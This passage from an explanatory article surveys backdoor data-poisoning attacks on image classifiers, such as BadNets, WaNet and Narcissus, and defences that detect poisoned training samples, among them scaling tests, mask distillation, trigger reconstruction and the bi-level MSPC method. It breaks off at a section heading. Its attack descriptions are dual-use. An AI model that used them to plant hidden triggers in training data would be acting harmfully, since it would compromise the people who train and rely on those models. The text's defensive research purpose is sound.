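# Detecting Poisoned Training Samples in Backdoor Attacks by Bi-Level Optimisation

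## Poisoned training data and two-level optimisation problems

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally except when an input contains a hidden trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch of coloured pixels that makes the classifier return a class chosen by the attacker, called the target label. Attackers often plant backdoors by altering some of the training examples, which is known as data poisoning. Most of the research concerns images, though attackers can also poison the text used to train language models. Some defences look for the altered examples, and several of these treat the search as two linked optimisation problems. One fits a description of the trigger, or a model, to part of the data, and the other selects which examples belong in that part.

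CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of 5,000 each. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 images from nine of the classes, pastes the same 5-by-5-pixel patch into the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them all as the tenth class. Only the patch connects these images to their new label, so training pushes the network to rely on it. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack of this kind on ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. The network still classified 88% of ordinary test images correctly, but it assigned every test image with the patch to the target label.

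The poison ratio, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, is 10% here. The target class has grown to 10,000 images, half of which carry the patch, so the ratio within that class is 50%. Some papers state the ratio per class, so the same attack can be reported as either 10% or 50%.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from two other kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate on clean test inputs in general, while targeted poisoning causes errors on particular clean inputs. A backdoor does not change the model's predictions on clean inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal it.

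### Who controls what

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what attackers and defenders can do when a user adopts a third party's dataset, training platform or finished model. Detecting poisoned samples belongs to the dataset case, in which the attacker can change only the data, while the defender controls the training set, the training schedule, the model and its later use. The defender can train any model on the full dataset, including the poisoned samples, to see how it responds to each sample, even if that model is certain to learn the backdoor. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label or the poison ratio.

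Backdoor attacks can be dirty-label or clean-label. A dirty-label attack changes labels as well as images, so a person who looks at a poisoned image of a frog can see that its label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, all the labels look correct. Pasting the trigger only onto images of the target class works badly because the network can recognise those images without the trigger, so a clean-label attack needs an additional technique to make the network learn it. Of the seven attacks below, only the label-consistent attack and Narcissus are clean-label, and each uses a different technique.

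- BadNets stamps one fixed patch on every chosen image and relabels it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a sticker to make a street-sign classifier take stop signs for speed limits.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture: the new image is α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original. In a face-recognition set of about 600,000 images, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only 115 such images for a success rate above 80%.
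- WaNet bends the picture slightly along a smooth random field and adds no new content. People who tried to tell its images from clean ones erred 28% of the time, as Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, report, against less than 8% for four earlier attacks.
- The label-consistent attack, a clean-label one by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, distorts images of the target class until their natural features are hard to classify, and then adds a patch.
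- Narcissus is also clean-label, but Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, optimise the trigger itself so that it resembles the target class as the network sees it. Altering 0.05% of the training set is enough.
- DFST restyles each picture with a generative network, for instance as if the sun were rising. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, thereby obtain a trigger whose pixels differ from image to image.
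- Adaptive-Blend aims to stop poisoned and clean samples from forming separate clusters inside the network, the sign on which many detectors rely. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, designed it. In the version that Pal and colleagues used, the attacker cuts a blended pattern into 16 pieces, shows only half of them in training, and leaves the correct label on half of the triggered images.

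The original versions of some of these attacks (BadNets, WaNet and DFST) let the attacker control training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, still lists WaNet among the attacks in which the attacker has this control. Pal and colleagues use WaNet's warped images but leave the training procedure unchanged. This probably makes the attack easier to detect, because Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained normally on warped images learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, which exposed it to an older defence. They fixed this by adding training images with random warps and correct labels.

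### Measuring a detector

An experiment by Turner and colleagues illustrates the usual measures of detection. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 images with a dirty-label attack, trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and ranked the whole set by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. About 20 of the 300 worst matches were poisoned. If those 300 images are treated as flagged, the true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned samples that a detector flags, is about 20%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples that it flags, is 280 out of 49,900, or about 0.6%. Precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is 20 out of 300, or about 7%.

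A low FPR can be misleading when few samples are poisoned. At Narcissus's poisoning ratio, a training set the size of CIFAR-10's contains 25 poisoned images. A detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10% would flag all 25 along with about 5,000 clean images, giving a precision of 0.5%. If 5,000 images were poisoned, the same rates would give a precision of 53%.

Many detectors give each sample a score and leave the cut-off to the user. Researchers report the AUROC for these detectors, which is the area under a curve that plots TPR against FPR at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. If two poisoned samples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned sample scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, random scoring gives 0.5, and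 a value below 0.5 means that clean samples tend to score higher than poisoned ones. Even when the AUROC is high, the defender still has to choose a cut-off by some other means.

The attack success rate (ASR) describes the model and not the detector: it is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

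where T adds the trigger to an image x, f with parameters θ is the trained model, and y is the true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. In CIFAR-10 these make up a tenth of the test set, so if they counted, even a clean model would seem to have an ASR near 10%. Chen and colleagues count a success only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.85. Small differences in ASR between papers may thus reflect the definition as much as the attack.

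### Removing samples, and what that requires

A defender can also train on the suspect data and repair the model afterwards, by pruning neurons that seem to carry the backdoor or by adjusting the weights with further training. Wu and colleagues class this as a separate stage of defence from the search for poisoned samples. Repair gives, at best, one clean model, and the poisoned samples stay in the dataset, where they can backdoor any later model trained on it. A defender who finds the samples can delete them, correct their labels, or use them to make an existing model unlearn the trigger.

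Deletion can fail even when very few poisoned samples are missed, though. In the CIFAR-10 example, a TPR of 99% leaves 50 patched images in the training set, and Narcissus shows that 25 can be enough for a well-made trigger. Picking out some clean samples is much easier, because a random draw from the example set is already 90% clean.

Turner and colleagues' little detector had two needs that turn out to be common, and awkward. It used a supply of images known to be clean (a base set), and someone had to decide to look at 300 images and not 100 or 3,000. Pal and colleagues checked twelve earlier defences for these two requirements. Four needed clean data and nine needed a hand-set threshold; STRIP, which superimposes other images on a sample and measures how much the prediction varies, needed both. Not one of the twelve was free of both requirements. (Pal and colleagues' own method is the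 only one in their comparison that is, so they did not choose the criteria at random.)

Clean data can be hard to get in practice. Pal and colleagues give the example of a project that predicts autism from home videos that parents film and upload. Nobody can supervise the filming, and a supervised child may behave differently. Checking samples by hand does not fully solve the problem, because clean-label attacks are designed to pass human inspection.

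Spectral Signatures, an early detector, scores samples by how strongly they stand out in the network's internal features. It sets its threshold so that it discards 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned samples. If the defender estimates 500 in the CIFAR-10 example, the method discards 750 images and leaves at least 4,250 of the 5,000 poisoned ones in place. If the defender estimates 5,000 and the attacker altered only 25, it discards 7,500 images, nearly all of them clean.

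### A problem inside a problem

A bi-level problem is an optimisation problem that contains another one. For every choice of an outer variable x, an inner problem has its own best answer y\*(x), and the outer objective depends on both:

$$\min_x F(x, y^*(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^*(x) = \arg\min_y G(x, y).$$

"Arg min" means the value of y at which the minimum occurs. For example, take the outer objective F = (x − 2)² + y² and the inner objective G = (y − x)². For any x, G is smallest when y = x. Substituting this into F gives (x − 2)² + x², which is 4 at x = 0 and x = 2 and has its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the solution is x = 1.

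Two shortcuts give the wrong answer. Minimising F over x and y together yields x = 2 and y = 0, with F = 0, but the inner problem does not allow that pair. Alternating optimisation solves for one variable while holding the other fixed, then swaps. The best x is 2 for any fixed y, so y then moves to 2 and the process stops at F = 4, twice the true minimum. Alternating leaves out the effect of x on y, which a solver can include with a hypergradient. Some detectors that look bi-level only alternate between two objectives, so they are not bi-level in the strict sense, which requires one problem to be nested inside the other.

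Attackers also use bi-level optimisation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the inner problem is to train the victim's model on the poisoned data and the outer problem is to adjust the poison to do the most damage.

For the defender, Pal and colleagues give a general form. Each of the N training samples gets an indicator wᵢ, which is 1 for a suspect and 0 for a sample presumed clean. The task is

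$$\min_{w \in \{0,1\}^N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - w_i)\, L(x_i, \mu^*(w)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu^*(w) = \arg\max_{\mu} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L(x_i, \mu).$$

The inner variable μ may be a mask that selects the trigger's pixels, or the parameters of a network. L is a loss that should be positive for poisoned samples and negative for clean ones. The inner problem chooses μ to maximise the loss on the suspected samples. The outer problem minimises the total loss on the samples still presumed clean. Moving any sample with a positive loss to the suspected set reduces this total.

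If L were positive for every sample, flagging the entire dataset would minimise the outer sum, because the sum would be empty and equal to zero. When clean samples have negative losses, each one wrongly flagged increases the sum.

A toy case with four images shows how the levels interact. Let μ have only two possible values, A and B, which could stand for two regions of the picture, with these losses:

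| | Image 1 (poisoned) | Image 2 (poisoned) | Image 3 (clean) | Image 4 (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under A | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Loss under B | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

If images 1 and 2 are the suspects, their total loss is higher under A (1.4) than under B (−0.9), so the inner solution is A, and the outer sum over images 3 and 4 is −1.6. If image 3 is the only suspect, the inner solution is B, and the outer sum over the other three images is −1.5. The first split is correct and has the lowest outer sum, but only by 0.1. No other split gets below −1.2. A defender who starts from the second split and alternates between the inner and outer problems will never leave it, because image 3 is the only image with a positive loss under B.

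Four images allow 2⁴ = 16 splits, few enough to check by hand. Forty images allow about a trillion. For CIFAR-10 the number is 2 to the power of 50,000, which has more than 15,000 digits, and each split has its own inner problem. Even if a defender knew that exactly 5,000 images were poisoned, the number of possible splits would still have about 7,000 digits. Practical methods therefore either alternate, with the risk just described, or use relaxation, which lets each wᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 so that they can use gradients to adjust it.

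The formula only helps if the loss L tends to separate poisoned samples from clean ones once μ is right, and the defender has to find such a loss without knowing the trigger. Pal and colleagues start from the observation that when they change an image's brightness by multiplying all its pixel values, the predicted class tends to stay the same if the image carries a trigger and to change if it does not.

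## Scaling tests, masks and recovered triggers

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, discovered this effect while looking for a way to screen the inputs of a model that the defender can query but not inspect. Earlier experiments had suggested that brightening a trigger does not weaken it. Since the defender does not know where the trigger is, Guo and colleagues brighten the whole image. They multiply every pixel value, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, by several whole numbers in turn. They also clip the results, which means setting anything above 1 back to 1. Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the share of these multipliers that leave the predicted class unchanged:

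$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\right].$$

C(x) is the class the model predicts for image x, S is the set of multipliers, and the bracketed term counts as 1 when the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues give 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 as an example of S, while Pal and colleagues use every whole number from 2 to 12. If a prediction stays the same under nine of those eleven multiplications, the SPC is 0.82. The defender flags every image whose SPC exceeds a chosen threshold, and can score training images the same way after training a model on the suspect data.

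The gap between triggered and clean images appears only in backdoored models. Guo and colleagues tracked the model's average confidence in its original prediction as the multiplier rose. Confidence fell for all images in a clean model, but in backdoored models it stayed fairly stable for triggered images and fell only for clean ones. Replacing the multiplication with added random noise of increasing strength lowered the average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.72.

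The mathematical reason they offer replaces the network with a much simpler model, kernel regression. This model predicts by a weighted vote of the training images, in which an image's weight shrinks quickly with its distance from the input. The score of the target label for a triggered input x is at least

$$\phi_t(x) \geq \frac{\sum_j K(x, x'_j)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i) + \sum_j K(x, x'_j)}, \qquad K(a, b) = e^{-2\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2},$$

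where the xᵢ are the clean training images, the x′ⱼ are the poisoned ones, and γ sets how fast the weight shrinks. A brightened image with a trigger lies closer to the poisoned images than to their clean counterparts, because the poisoned ones share its trigger. If there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, the poisoned ones therefore hold more than half of the vote.

Equal numbers of clean and poisoned images would mean a poison ratio of 50%, but the experiments mostly used 5 to 10%. At 10% there are nine clean images for every poisoned one, so the average poisoned image would need more than nine times the weight of the average clean one, which the proof does not establish. The proof also lets pixel values grow past 1, whereas the actual test clips them.

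Still, the test did well in the first experiments. On CIFAR-10 test images, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 against BadNets, 0.95 against the label-consistent attack and 0.92 against WaNet, compared with STRIP's 0.48 against WaNet. Guo and colleagues also lowered the poison ratio of BadNets to 0.4%, at which the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the triggered images that fooled the model, but it was only above 0.8 for all triggered images, which is the full set that someone cleaning training data wants to find. Guo and colleagues warn that the test may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs), perhaps because networks fit the clean images so closely that brightening doesn't change their predictions on those images either.

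### When brightening misleads

Clipping is a serious weakness of SPC. Suppose a grey patch with pixel value 0.5 sits on a background of 0.2. Doubling gives 1 and 0.4, so the patch stands out more. Multiplying by 5 gives 1 for both, because values are capped at 1, and the patch disappears. When Pal and colleagues examined poisoned images with a low SPC, they found that the trigger had either clipped away or merged with its background. In one CIFAR-10 image, a blended trigger had almost disappeared at a multiplier of 7. Guo and colleagues had not included Blended among their six attacks, and Pal and colleagues found SPC no better than chance against it on CIFAR-10.

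Clean images can fail in the opposite direction, by keeping their original predicted class when scaled. If all of an object's pixel values are below 0.08, none reaches 1 even at a multiplier of 12, so the object keeps its shape and the model still recognises it. Less often, an image turns completely white, and the model happens to assign white images to the original class.

In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) give much the same account and add that pure black and pure white pixels do not change when multiplied and clipped. In their tests on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.64 against Blended and 0.67 against WaNet. The WaNet figure is far below the 0.92 that Guo and colleagues reported. The two groups may have used different versions of the attack, one in which the attacker controls training and one in which the attacker does not.

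They also measured false positives separately for clean images of the target class. Under BadNets, SCALE-UP flagged 73% of these, against 29% of clean images in general. This is probably because a backdoored model tends to assign distorted images to the target label, so clean images of that class also appear consistent. At that rate, a defender in the earlier CIFAR-10 example would throw away about 3,600 of the 5,000 clean images in the target class. Uneven class sizes can also raise the FPR. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested SCALE-UP on versions of MNIST in which one class was larger than the other nine. The FPR was 18% when that class was twice as large and 84% when it was 100 times as large.

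Hou and colleagues' own detector, IBD-PSC, scales the parameters of the model's batch-normalisation layers instead of pixels. These parameters rescale the network's internal signals and have no upper limit, so scaling them avoids clipping.

Another possible remedy is to keep the pixel test but apply it only to the part of the image that contains the trigger. SPC cannot do this because it multiplies every pixel by the same factor, and its formula cannot adapt to the data, even if the defender has already found a thousand poisoned images with the same patch.

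### The smallest sufficient mask

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, developed a way to find the pixels that matter. For each image, their method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part that still makes the model give the same output. It fits a mask m, a grid with one value between 0 and 1 per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it:

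$$\min_m \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_m) \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta\, TV(m), \qquad x_m = x \odot m + (1 - m) \odot \delta.$$

Here f gives the network's raw class scores or its last internal features, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term penalises any change in the output, and the second penalises a large mask. The third, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the mask smooth. The constants α and β balance the terms. The replacement colour δ is drawn at random at each optimisation step. If δ were always black, the mask could not show whether a black pixel matters, because the pixel would look the same whether or not the mask kept it.

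The L1 norm of the finished mask is roughly a count of the pixels the model needs. For a CIFAR-10 image, it lies between 0 and 1,024. Huang and colleagues fitted masks on networks they had backdoored with eleven attacks. The masks of clean images were large and followed the main object, while those of poisoned images were small, even for the eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image.

To check that the small masks had captured the working part of the trigger, the researchers kept the trigger only where the mask exceeded 0.05 and restored the original pixels elsewhere. For the whole-image attacks, this left about 40% of the picture altered. They then trained new networks on the reduced triggers and tested those networks with the full triggers. The attack success rate hardly fell, and for three attacks, including WaNet, it rose slightly. This is good evidence that a network learns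 only part of a large trigger.

Huang and colleagues' method, Cognitive Distillation, flags an image if the L1 norm of its mask is at or below a threshold. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its AUROC on the training set averaged 0.96 over eleven attacks and six network designs. The best of five earlier detectors, which looks for artefacts in an image's frequency spectrum, averaged 0.85. Cognitive Distillation's weakest result was 0.89, against DFST. On BadNets it scored 0.94, below STRIP's 0.98.

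How to set the threshold is less clear. For test inputs, Huang and colleagues take a small set of images known to be clean, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their mask norms, and set

$$t = \mu - \gamma\sigma,$$

where the defender chooses γ. For a training set they suggest flagging images whose norms are significantly below the mean or median, without fixing how far below. Pal and colleagues list the method as needing clean data but no manual threshold, which is a little generous, since γ is itself a manual setting. The training-set rule needs no clean data, but it leaves the cut-off to the defender's judgement. In an experiment on unlearning backdoors, Huang and colleagues avoided the question by treating the 2.5% of images with the smallest masks as poisoned and the 70% with the largest as clean.

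A small mask does not prove tampering either. Huang and colleagues applied the method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 facial attributes, and looked at the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for each attribute. For gender, these images revealed two well-known shortcuts in the dataset, blond hair and heavy makeup. Nobody had planted these shortcuts, so a defender who deleted the images as poison would be removing ordinary photographs, although the shortcuts may deserve attention for other reasons.

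Cognitive Distillation solves a separate optimisation problem for each image, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. If 5,000 images carry the same patch, the method has to find it in each one without using what it found in the others. This is an advantage when the trigger differs from image to image. When the trigger is fixed, though, the method does not use the fact that the model's predictions for thousands of images depend on the same few pixels, which is strong evidence of an attack.

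### Rebuilding the trigger

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) estimates one pattern from many images at once and then removes the training samples that fit it. It assumes that the attacker adds a faint pattern v to each poisoned image, clipping the result where necessary, so that subtracting v nearly restores the original. The defender has no clean data and begins by training a network on the suspect set.

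Let s be a possible source class, from which the attacker may have taken images, and t a possible target class. If the guess is right, adding the pattern to images of class s should turn their predictions into t. Subtracting it from the poisoned images labelled t should turn their predictions into something else. Xiang and colleagues therefore search for the v that maximises

$$J_{st}(v) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \log\left(1 - p_t(x - v)\right) + \lambda \frac{1}{|D_s|} \sum_{x \in D_s} \log p_t(x + v),$$

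where D_s and D_t are the training images with those labels, p_t is the probability that the network gives to class t, and λ, normally 1, balances the two aims. The search starts at v = 0, takes small steps along the gradient, and stops as soon as the pattern moves 95% of the images in D_s to class t. Stopping early keeps the pattern small.

They repeat this for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For a genuine backdoor, a very faint pattern is enough, while other pairs need a much stronger one. A statistical test then checks whether the smallest pattern is too small to be a coincidence, given the sizes found for the other classes, and reports an attack if the p-value is below 0.05. The pair with the smallest pattern in the suspected target class gives the final estimate v̂. The last step removes every image labelled t̂, the inferred target class, for which

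$$f(x - \hat{v}) \neq \hat{t},$$

where f now stands for the predicted class. The defender has to choose a significance level and a few settings for the search, but does not need to guess how many samples are poisoned.

Xiang and colleagues tested 18 attacks, combining six patterns with one, three or nine source classes. Each attack used 500 to 600 poisoned images. One pattern was a chessboard that changed pixel values by only 2/255. They used a wide and a compact version of ResNet-18. The method detected every attack and identified the correct target class on both networks, with one false alarm among twelve networks trained on clean data. It removed 83% to 100% of the poisoned images and 0 to 21% of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 4.9%.

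In the case with the lowest TPR, 85 of the 500 poisoned images stayed in the data, but the attack succeeded only 3.5% of the time after retraining. Missed samples therefore do far less damage here than with Narcissus.

The subtraction term in J is essential. When Xiang and colleagues dropped it and searched only for a pattern that pushed images into the target class, the TPR for the six single-source attacks ranged from 0 to 96%. It was 0 for the chessboard because a few patches of the board were enough to fool the network. Subtracting those patches from a poisoned image leaves the rest of the board, which still works as a trigger. A pattern can therefore activate the backdoor without being the one the attacker used, but a defender needs something close to the attacker's pattern to clean the data.

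Results outside the original setting are much weaker. Lin and colleagues tested trigger reconstruction against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with one class twice as large as the others, and the TPR ranged from 10% for Narcissus to 74% for BadNets. Part of the decline is expected because several of these attacks warp the image or tailor the trigger to each image, which subtracting a single pattern cannot undo. When the large class was 100 times the size of the others, the TPR was 14% for BadNets and no higher than 20% for any attack. The search probably has too little data to recover the pattern when each source class has so few images.

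Even with balanced classes, most of the images in the subtraction term are clean. In the original experiments with one source class, D_t contained 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, so about 91% were clean. After flagging suspects, the method could estimate the pattern again from them alone, get a sharper result, and use it to correct the list. Xiang and colleagues instead fit the pattern once and select the samples once. In the notation of the general bi-level form, the fit treats every image in the target class as a suspect (wᵢ = 1), and the final values of w are never used in the inner problem. Pal and colleagues' bi-level method, MSPC, does use the selected suspects to refit, but it fits a shared mask instead of an added pattern and selects the suspects with a version of the scaling test.

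## MSPC: fitting one shared mask while choosing suspects

Mask-aware SPC, or MSPC, keeps the scaling test but changes the image that goes into it. Pal and colleagues first subtract a small constant τ from every pixel value of an image x, and then multiply the result by a mask m:

$$x^m = (x - \tau) \odot m.$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the shifted pixel, and a value of 0 turns it black. All the training images share one mask, which the method has to find without being given the trigger.

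The shift and the mask both help a trigger stay visible as the image is brightened. In the plain test, the earlier grey patch with pixel value 0.5 merges with its background of 0.2 from a multiplier of 5 upwards. Pal and colleagues set the shift τ to 0.1, which lowers the two values to 0.4 and 0.1, so the patch stays visible up to a multiplier of 9. If the mask also turns the background black, the background stays black at every multiplier and the patch never merges with it.

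Subtracting 0.1 makes the darkest pixels negative, and clipping then turns them black. This removes the very dark objects that let some clean images pass the plain test, but it would also remove a trigger made of very dark pixels. Such a trigger could only show up against brighter surroundings, so the mask would have to keep those too. The per-image masks of Huang and colleagues, which use random replacement colours, avoid this weakness.

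The mask controls which parts of the picture remain and, through values between 0 and 1, how strongly the test brightens them. The test multiplies each pixel by both n and its mask value m, so a mask value of 0.25 turns the multipliers 2 to 12 into 0.5 to 3. At a mask value of 0.08, the largest multiplier becomes 0.96, so the pixel cannot clip.

### The score

The MSPC score compares the model's prediction for the original image with its predictions for the masked image at each multiplier:

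$$\ell_{\text{MSPC}}(x, m) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} \phi_n(x, m), \qquad \phi_n(x, m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(n \cdot x^m) = C(x) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As before, C gives the predicted class and S contains the whole numbers from 2 to 12. Pal and colleagues call this quantity a loss, although a high value marks a suspicious image. The loss does not include the training labels, which matter only earlier, when the defender trains the model on the suspect data.

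If k of the eleven predictions agree with the original, the score is

$$\frac{k - (11 - k)}{11} = \frac{2k - 11}{11}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 2/11. It is never zero because 11 is odd; five agreements give −0.09 and six give 0.09. The method flags every image with a positive score, meaning at least six agreements. In one experiment with a patch trigger and a fitted mask, poisoned images scored 0.99 on average (almost eleven agreements) and clean ones scored −0.68 (fewer than two).

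Pal and colleagues present the zero threshold as automatic, and the defender has no cut-off to tune. But the threshold is a majority vote across the multipliers, equivalent to flagging images whose masked SPC exceeds 0.5, so its strictness depends on which multipliers are used. For example, if an image keeps its class up to a multiplier of 6 and loses it from 7 onwards, it keeps its class at five of the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12 and counts as clean. With multipliers 2 to 10, the same image keeps its class at five of nine, and the method flags it.

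### Fitting the mask

In the general bi-level form, μ is now the mask and L is the MSPC score, so the inner problem should look for the mask that gives the suspects the highest scores. Gradient descent cannot do this directly because the score changes only when a predicted class flips. A small change to the mask usually leaves the score unchanged, which makes the gradient zero.

Pal and colleagues therefore compare the model's full class probabilities instead of only the winning class. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second departs from the first:

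$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the original image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the masked image gets 0.51 and 0.49, the divergence is 0.35. If it gets 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is 0.38. φ drops from 1 to −1 between these two cases, but the divergence barely changes, and its slope gives the direction in which to adjust the mask.

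With F for the model's class probabilities, the inner problem becomes

$$m^*(w) = \arg\min_{m} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\left(F(x_i) \,\|\, F(n \cdot x_i^m)\right) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The indicators wᵢ restrict the first term to suspected samples. The mask should keep enough of each suspected image for the model to give the same output at every multiplier. The second term, which Pal and colleagues take from Huang and colleagues' per-image method, adds a penalty of λ for each fully kept pixel. Without this penalty, the mask could keep large parts of the image that contribute nothing to the trigger.

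The outer problem uses the score itself:

$$\min_{w \in \{0,1\}^N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - w_i)\, \ell_{\text{MSPC}}(x_i, m^*(w)).$$

This pair of problems is bi-level in the strict sense.

However, the two levels measure slightly different things. If the model gives an image class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and masking changes them to 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is only 0.02, but the predicted class flips. The mask is then nearly perfect for this image by the inner problem's measure, but the result counts as a disagreement in the outer problem. This is probably uncommon among poisoned images, because networks tend to be very confident on images that contain a trigger.

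### Why one mask serves every image

The score can separate poisoned from clean images only because all the images share one mask. A shared mask over the trigger preserves what the poisoned images have in common but removes most of what the model needs to recognise a clean image. If each image had its own mask, a well-fitted one would preserve the predictions of clean images too, because every image contains some set of pixels sufficient for its own prediction. All the scores would then be high, which is why Cognitive Distillation compares mask sizes instead.

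A shared mask fitted to the suspects can also expose poisoned images that the plain test missed. That test may miss an image whose patch merges with a bright background. Once other images with the same patch have shaped the mask, the mask removes the background, and the image now keeps its class.

A hypothetical example shows how the penalty weight λ can lead the mask to keep the trigger. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images has 2,845 poisoned and 8,505 clean suspects. Keeping the 25 pixels of the trigger patch lowers the divergence by 2 for each poisoned suspect. This gain averages 0.114 over all 50,000 images, and the penalty for those pixels is 25λ, so the patch is worth keeping if λ is below about 0.0046. Suppose also that keeping 400 pixels in the middle of the picture lowers the divergence by 1 for half of the clean suspects. The average gain is then 0.085 and the penalty is 400λ,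 so these pixels are worth keeping only if λ is below about 0.0002. Any λ between the two limits keeps the patch and drops the middle, even though three quarters of the suspects are clean.

The real gains are unknown, and Pal and colleagues do not report their value of λ. Still, the example shows why the suspects need not be mostly poisoned. A small set of pixels that helps many images scores better than a large set that helps somewhat more images. The argument assumes that the clean suspects need many pixels, or different pixels from one another. Huang and colleagues found that the masks of clean images are large and follow the main object, which supports this assumption. However, objects in CIFAR-10 often sit near the middle, so their masks must overlap a good deal.

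A clean image can sometimes keep its predicted class with few pixels left. Pal and colleagues give the example of a cat picture in which multiplying the pixel values by 9 wiped out the animal and left a yellow patch, but the model still predicted "cat". It also predicted "cat" when they pasted the patch onto a black image and onto one with faint random noise, but not when they pasted it onto another photograph. Evidence too weak to affect the prediction in an ordinary picture can therefore decide the class when nearly everything else is black, as it usually is in a masked image. If the shared mask happens to leave such evidence in a clean image, the image can pass the test and end up among the suspects.

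How well one mask works should also depend on the attack. A fixed patch is the ideal case. A blended pattern covers the whole picture but is the same in every poisoned image, and Pal and colleagues suggest that the mask finds the part of the pattern the model relies on. WaNet warps every image along the same field, but the resulting pixels differ from image to image, and DFST's restyling has no fixed position. The AUROC against DFST was only 0.58, the lowest in Pal and colleagues' experiments. When Hou and colleagues ran the released code with its default settings on the version of WaNet that adds randomly warped images with correct labels, it found only 55% of the poisoned samples.

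### The alternating algorithm

The defender begins by training a model on the full suspect dataset. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues train a ResNet-18 for 182 epochs, or passes through the data. They leave out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, because it can weaken the backdoor, and the scaling test needs a model that has learned the backdoor well. The model's parameters do not change after this point. The rest of the procedure adjusts only m and w:

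1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Compute the score of each training image under the current mask. Set wᵢ to 1 if the score is positive and to 0 if it is negative.
3. Hold w fixed and update the mask by gradient descent on the inner problem. For CIFAR-10 this takes 10 epochs with batches of 1,000 images, a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. For the two larger datasets, Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it takes 5 epochs.
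4. Return to step 2, for a total of four outer rounds.

The method flags images by their final scores, and Pal and colleagues rank the images by the same scores to compute the AUROC. The results do not seem to depend on a precise choice of τ, since the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.9 for most of the shifts they tried.

The whole search takes less compute than training the model. In each round, scoring CIFAR-10 at eleven multipliers takes the equivalent of 11 passes through the dataset. If the mask update skips images with wᵢ = 0 and there are about 11,000 suspects, its ten epochs at eleven multipliers add roughly 25 more. Four rounds therefore take fewer than 150 passes, about 44 of which need no gradients.

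Step 2 solves the outer problem exactly for the current mask. With the mask fixed, each image adds its own term to the sum, regardless of the other images. The defender can therefore assign each image by the sign of its score, without comparing the enormous number of possible splits. This means w needs no relaxation and stays at 0 or 1. Pal and colleagues relax the mask instead.

### What the outer step ignores

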